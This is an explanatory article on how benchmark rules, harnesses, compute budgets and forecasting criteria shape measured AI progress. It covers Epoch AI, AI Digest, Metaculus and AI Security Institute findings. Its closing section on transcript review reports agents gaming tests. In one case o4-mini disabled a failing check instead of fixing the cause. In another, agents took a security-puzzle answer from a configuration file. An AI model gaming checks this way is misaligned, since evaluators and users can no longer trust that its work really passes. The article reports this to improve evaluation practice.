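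Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on four measures of progress, then checked how well each curve predicted the later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures: the Capabilities Index, the mathematics index, and the research organization METR's measure of the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best predicted the later results on these three. Reasoning models began higher and improved two to three times as fast.

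Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was about 4.8 points above the line for other models. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, which is tiny by AI Impacts' standards. The change in slope had a much larger effect. By June 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162, nearly three years ahead of the old line, which would have reached about 144.

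A formula that measures only single jumps would miss most of this. AI Impacts describes a similar change in the best superconductors in 1987, with both a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate and a rise in the yearly rate from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

Reasoning models may not account for all of the acceleration, however. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. In the scores behind the two-line result, the best non-reasoning model gained only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Non-reasoning models were therefore improving faster too, which a single line through both years hides. The flat first year may be partly noise, since Epoch's uncertainty ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are about nine and seven points wide.

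At about the same time, developers also used more computing for each answer and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the effects of these changes from the effect of reasoning itself. Its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and supply the rewards, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

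Combining dozens of benchmarks reduces the influence of a trick that works on only one of them, but not of a change that affects most of them at once, such as more computing per answer. The fourth measure in Epoch's study comes closest to holding conditions fixed. It uses WeirdML, a test that gives each model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those scores best, with no sign of acceleration. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break in the trend.

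## How forecasters and evaluators write their rules

WeirdML gives every model five attempts and no outside tools, so its scores from different years are easy to compare. People who write forecasting questions must choose such conditions years ahead, without knowing which methods others will invent. Their resolution criteria usually accept any method, exclude particular methods, or accept whatever a named source reports.

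### Any method, some methods or a named source

The question *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, on the prediction-market site Manifold, counts a FrontierMath result from any fully automated system. A rule that accepts any method can't go out of date, and it suits someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do by whatever means. But it also counts unforeseen shortcuts. Under such a rule, a forecasting question about SimpleQA could have resolved as soon as models got web search, even if their recall hadn't improved.

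Excluding particular methods keeps the score closer to the target ability, as the ban on calculators did for MATH. But rule writers can only exclude methods that already exist or are easy to imagine. The calculator ban did not apply when o1 raised the MATH record by reasoning at length, so a forecaster who wanted to exclude heavy computation per answer would have needed another rule.

Relying on a named source prevents arguments at the deadline, but it lets the source change the question. AI Digest ran a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its rating system and dropped one of the areas, persuasion, so the question about persuasion had no answer. OpenAI also began to track chemical and biological risks differently. In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) wrote in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that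 the question about those risks would resolve as ambiguous, but Epoch AI lists it as a yes in the final results. The organizers evidently decided that the new category was close enough to the old one.

A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. The survey covered OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. About a tenth of the tasks also use live web data, so they can change without anyone editing them.

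### "Which AI systems count?"

For its benchmark questions, AI Digest wrote a general principle under this heading instead of a list of banned tools. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* reproduces the text. Any AI system counts if it works under realistic conditions and "doesn't have unfair advantages over human baseliners", the people whose results serve as the comparison. Tools and extra software are fine on two conditions:

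- The AI can't have a systematic advantage that the people lacked, such as internet access or the chance to have many answers graded automatically.
- The computing can't cost more than the wages of a person who does the same task equally well.

The rule specifically excludes pass@k on FrontierMath. In pass@k, a system submits *k* answers and gets credit if a grader who knows the right answer finds it among them. AI Digest's reason was that mathematicians have to produce one correct answer.

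The organizers applied the principle differently to different tests. They rejected o3's score of 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts, and a programmer fixing a real bug can't use the hidden tests to choose among five repairs. But they accepted a result on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 half-hour attempts at each problem and kept the best. That run cost about $1,300, compared with about $1,500 for a typical human expert. The two decisions are consistent if a model may keep its best attempt only when the real job allows it, since an engineer speeding up a program can time every version and keep the fastest.

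A principle like this can cover methods that nobody has thought of yet, which a list can't. But someone has to judge each case, often without the necessary facts. OpenAI hadn't said what o3 cost to run on FrontierMath, so the organizers estimated the cost and marked o3's score of 24 percent as unconfirmed.

Traders on Manifold had the same difficulty with another OpenAI score. The company reported that o3-mini scored 32 percent on FrontierMath using Python and OpenAI's own software, more than twice Epoch's figure for the model. An earlier Manifold market had paid out on a score above 30 percent, but the traders didn't know whether AI Digest would accept the result. One trader compared the result to an SAT (US college admissions test) score earned with unlimited time, internet access and ten tries. Another replied that a system that revises its own answers without seeing the answer key hasn't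 cheated, and that the whole system matters more than the model inside it.

The second trader read AI Digest's rule more accurately, since it allows such software, but the first had a good reason not to put the 32 percent on a trend line with Epoch's scores. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7 percent, so whether the 30 percent threshold was met no longer depended on which trader was right. The ban on pass@k may have mattered more. Near the end of 2025, a trader cited Epoch's finding that, across all its runs of all models, 57 percent of the problems had been solved at least once.

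### One unified system

Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" has a much more specific rule. A "single unified software system" must pass a Turing test, reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section from images of the pages, and play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, among other things. The word "unified" excludes a bundle of specialist programs, each built for one task.

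Language models made that boundary harder to draw. A general model that writes its own game-playing program, as GPT-6 Astra did for a maze in ARC-AGI-3, can be seen as both a single system and a builder of specialist programs. The SAT requirement allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which made sense for a system that learned from a chosen set of problems. Developers now train models on much of the web and rarely publish the contents, so outsiders can't check whether a model meets this limit.

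Some people therefore bet more on a question's requirements than on AI progress. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet "no" because of the game and the word "unified". That market had replaced Metaculus's detailed conditions with agreement among "industry experts", and a commenter refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. A vaguer rule avoids outdated details but makes it harder to predict who will decide and how.

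### Forecasting the ruling as well as the result

Suppose a question asks whether an AI will pass 90 percent on some test by next December, and its rules don't mention tools. A forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a result with tools will count. With tools, an AI has an 80 percent chance of reaching the threshold, and without them it has a 30 percent chance. The forecast is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

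or 65 percent. A second forecaster agrees completely about the AI but puts the chance that tools will count at 20 percent. That person's forecast is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40 percent. Anyone who sees only the two final numbers will think that the forecasters disagree about AI progress.

Squared error can measure how much of the uncertainty concerns the ruling. It is the square of the difference between a forecast and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. The first forecaster can expect a squared error of 0.2275. Knowing the ruling in advance would lower that by 23 percent, to 0.175, so most of the uncertainty in this example is about AI.

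That can reverse as the deadline approaches. Suppose a model has already passed the threshold with tools, while models without tools remain far behind. The chance of a yes is now 98 percent if the ruling allows tools and 2 percent if it doesn't. The forecast is 69 percent, hardly different from before, but knowing the ruling would now remove 91 percent of the expected squared error. A question about whether any model would pass 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026 would have been in roughly this position after GPT-6 Astra passed 90 percent with its own memory features but fell far short without them.

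Forecasters can deal with this by publishing all three numbers, and question writers can ask two questions, one with tools and one without. Either approach takes more work, and neither helps with a method nobody has thought to ask about.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for a set of AI forecasts on Metaculus. Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the forecasts looked more than six years ahead, so the other 42 can't all be assumed to be badly worded.

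Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, these errors roughly cancelled out. About 70 percent of the forecasts did better than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible range. The average log score, which is higher when a forecaster gave more probability to what happened, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the numerical questions that Metaculus had resolved.

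The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and the reading comprehension test QuALITY.

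In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts from the following years. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025, he predicted 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models passed that figure within months. He also predicted 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by then, but the best score was already 53 percent at the end of 2025.

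Some forecasters were closer or erred in the other direction. AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. The survey's median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 20 points too low on Cybench, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld. Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of those ranges contained it.

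*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. Both had worked on forecasts of rapid progress, so not every forecaster underestimates it.

### Misjudged progress or unexpected wording?

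Several large errors have little to do with rules about methods. The survey's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion, a figure that doesn't depend on any harness or calculator. Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year, but of 33 written explanations that Epoch AI read, only two clearly made that mistake, while nine clearly used the right meaning.

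Famous unsolved problems are an even better test, because a proof counts however someone finds it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. Todd gave a 7 percent chance that it would happen by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that it would happen that year. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

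Todd says his forecasts were low partly because he wasn't sure the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. His FrontierMath forecast of 32 percent was too low even without the benchmark's June 2026 corrections, since models had already passed that score on the original version.

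Better tools don't explain much of the error on MATH either. Models passed 90 percent without tools in 2024, so a strict rule and a lenient one would soon have produced similar results.

In other cases the two causes can't be separated. For FrontierMath, AI Digest showed respondents OpenAI's own score for o3, about 25 percent, but resolved the question using Epoch's tests, where o3's highest score was 18.7 percent. People who saw the higher number before forecasting gave forecasts that were about 10 percent too high. Because nobody asked them which conditions they had in mind, we can't tell whether they expected too much progress or correctly predicted how far scores would rise under OpenAI's conditions.

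The miss on Cybench has a similar problem. The survey gave 35 percent as the best score at the time, but a US government team had already measured 45 percent for o1. Respondents who added their expected gain to the survey's figure would have started 10 points too low, which is half of the final error.

Prieto looked for a common cause behind the biggest misses in the Metaculus tournament and found none. He did find that forecasters underestimated benchmarks, but not hardware or publications. New methods could explain this, since only the benchmarks can rise because of a new method, or AI itself may have improved fastest on the benchmarks. He compared each forecast with the official answer, which already includes someone's decision about what counts. To find the effect of wording, someone would have to rescore each forecast under every reasonable reading of its rules. On Penn Treebank, rescoring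 under a different reading changed the same forecast from too optimistic to too cautious.

Forecasters probably made most of their large errors by misjudging progress, since large errors also appear where the method makes no difference. The wording of a rule matters more when a score is close to a threshold or when comparing forecasters' accuracy.

### Paired scores and ablations

Evaluators have an advantage over forecasters because the model already exists and anyone with access can retest it under other conditions. The simplest way to account for a new method is to publish scores with and without it, as ARC Prize did for Astra's memory features. An ablation makes the same comparison for a single component.

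Routine choices about how to run a test can affect the score as much as a new model does. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold, another name for the harness, altered GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that its model's score on a test of customer-service agents differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to the model. OpenAI ran 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because it had trouble with the software that the other tasks needed.

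Epoch suggests using a standard harness to compare models and the best available product to find out what AI can do. Publishing both results costs more but lets readers choose between them.

If testers want to know what each component contributed, the number of combinations to run doubles with each one added. Three components, such as memory, code and web search, require eight combinations, and five require 32. Detecting small differences also takes many questions. Epoch tried various prompts and settings for one model on GPQA Diamond and got scores from 74 to 80 percent. With only 198 questions on the test, a score near 77 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two independent runs has one of about 4, so the 6-point spread could easily have been due to chance.

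Paired scores can't isolate the effect of a method that a company has built into the model. Readers also still have to decide which of the two scores to use, but they won't accidentally compare one company's higher score with another's lower one.

### Scores at many computing budgets

Candidate search, long reasoning and repeated attempts all use more compute at test time, so a single score reflects both the model's ability and the tester's compute budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the budget matters. Most of its authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

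They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five tests. When a model's record grew too long, software had the model summarize it. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right or, for HealthBench, how many points it earned. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

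For each token budget, the researchers calculated the share of attempts that had succeeded within it, which gives a curve that rises with the budget. The table shows the average gain between the largest budget that testers normally use and the largest in the experiment. The last column divides that gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
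|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 12 problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Terminal-Bench appears to benefit from more than the usual budget, although McFadyen and colleagues describe it as having little to gain. Its budget grew by only about a third, but its scores rose faster per doubling than those on Humanity's Last Exam (last column). The researchers' curves also show all six models still improving when they reached the limit. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench gained little however the gain is measured, at least with this simple harness.

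The FrontierMath figure is uncertain. Each of the 12 problems is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems per model. These problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

Newer models generally solved harder tasks and were more reliable, and some of that advantage appeared only at large budgets. A tester who keeps the small budget that was normal a few years ago may therefore understate recent progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing old and new models at equal budgets over a wide range.

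Their scoring gives the model more credit than most users would, because an attempt counts as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to tell which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't. AI Digest's rule would exclude the larger gain, because the people in its comparison couldn't keep guessing until a grader confirmed an answer. The larger gain is relevant to work with a reliable checker, such as code with good tests or proofs in Lean.

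Budget curves also take a lot of computing to produce. On SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks with ten attempts each and a limit of 30 million tokens per attempt could use as many as 30 billion tokens per model, although most attempts ended sooner. A large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one, so equal token counts don't mean equal computing. Measuring budgets in dollars avoids that problem, but the result depends on which prices the tester uses, as with o3 on ARC-AGI-1.

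### Fresh and private questions

New questions remove the benefit of leaked answers, but evaluators have to keep writing them. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion among Epoch AI staff, one speaker estimated that most benchmarks last only months and very good ones a year or two.

Private questions stay useful longer if they don't leak, but testing a model requires sending it the questions. Epoch notes that independent companies that host a model often protect data better than the developer's own service, so testers may prefer them for private tests. However, using these hosts can introduce errors that lower the score. Some hosts cut answers short, and in one case the requested level of reasoning never reached the host, so OpenAI's open model performed the same at all three levels.

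Evaluators can also use problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced a set that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. In September 2026, Epoch followed it with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which an AI has to prove or disprove in Lean within a fixed budget (Epoch AI, *AI in math*).

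Both sets include only problems whose solutions a computer can check, which leaves out much of mathematics. Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it, so there is no human score to compare with a score of ten out of 68. Once a solution is published, the problem is no longer a good test, because later models can look up the solution or learn it in training. A problem may also be listed as open only because people have overlooked an old paper that solves most of it. In a similar case, GPT-5.4 Pro found a forgotten preprint for a FrontierMath problem.

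Freshness does nothing about a change of tools. A model with Python has the same advantage on next year's AIME as on this year's.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what an agent did during a test, including its searches and the programs it ran. Reading transcripts can reveal a new mechanism that the score doesn't show. In the review that found copied bug fixes and puzzle solutions, CAISI also found that o4-mini had passed five SWE-bench Verified tasks with repairs that wouldn't have worked in practice. In one, o4-mini disabled a failing check in the program instead of fixing the cause. The reviewers also found that agents had taken the answer to a security puzzle from a configuration file that was never meant to contain it.

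Reviewing transcripts takes fewer resources than rerunning a test, and it can uncover methods that nobody thought to ban. Evaluators still have to decide which methods are acceptable, and an automated reviewer will miss some cases. Review is least effective when an agent recalls the answer from its training. An agent that copies a bug fix from the web leaves a record of the page it opened, but one that learned the same fix in training may leave a transcript that looks like skilled programming.
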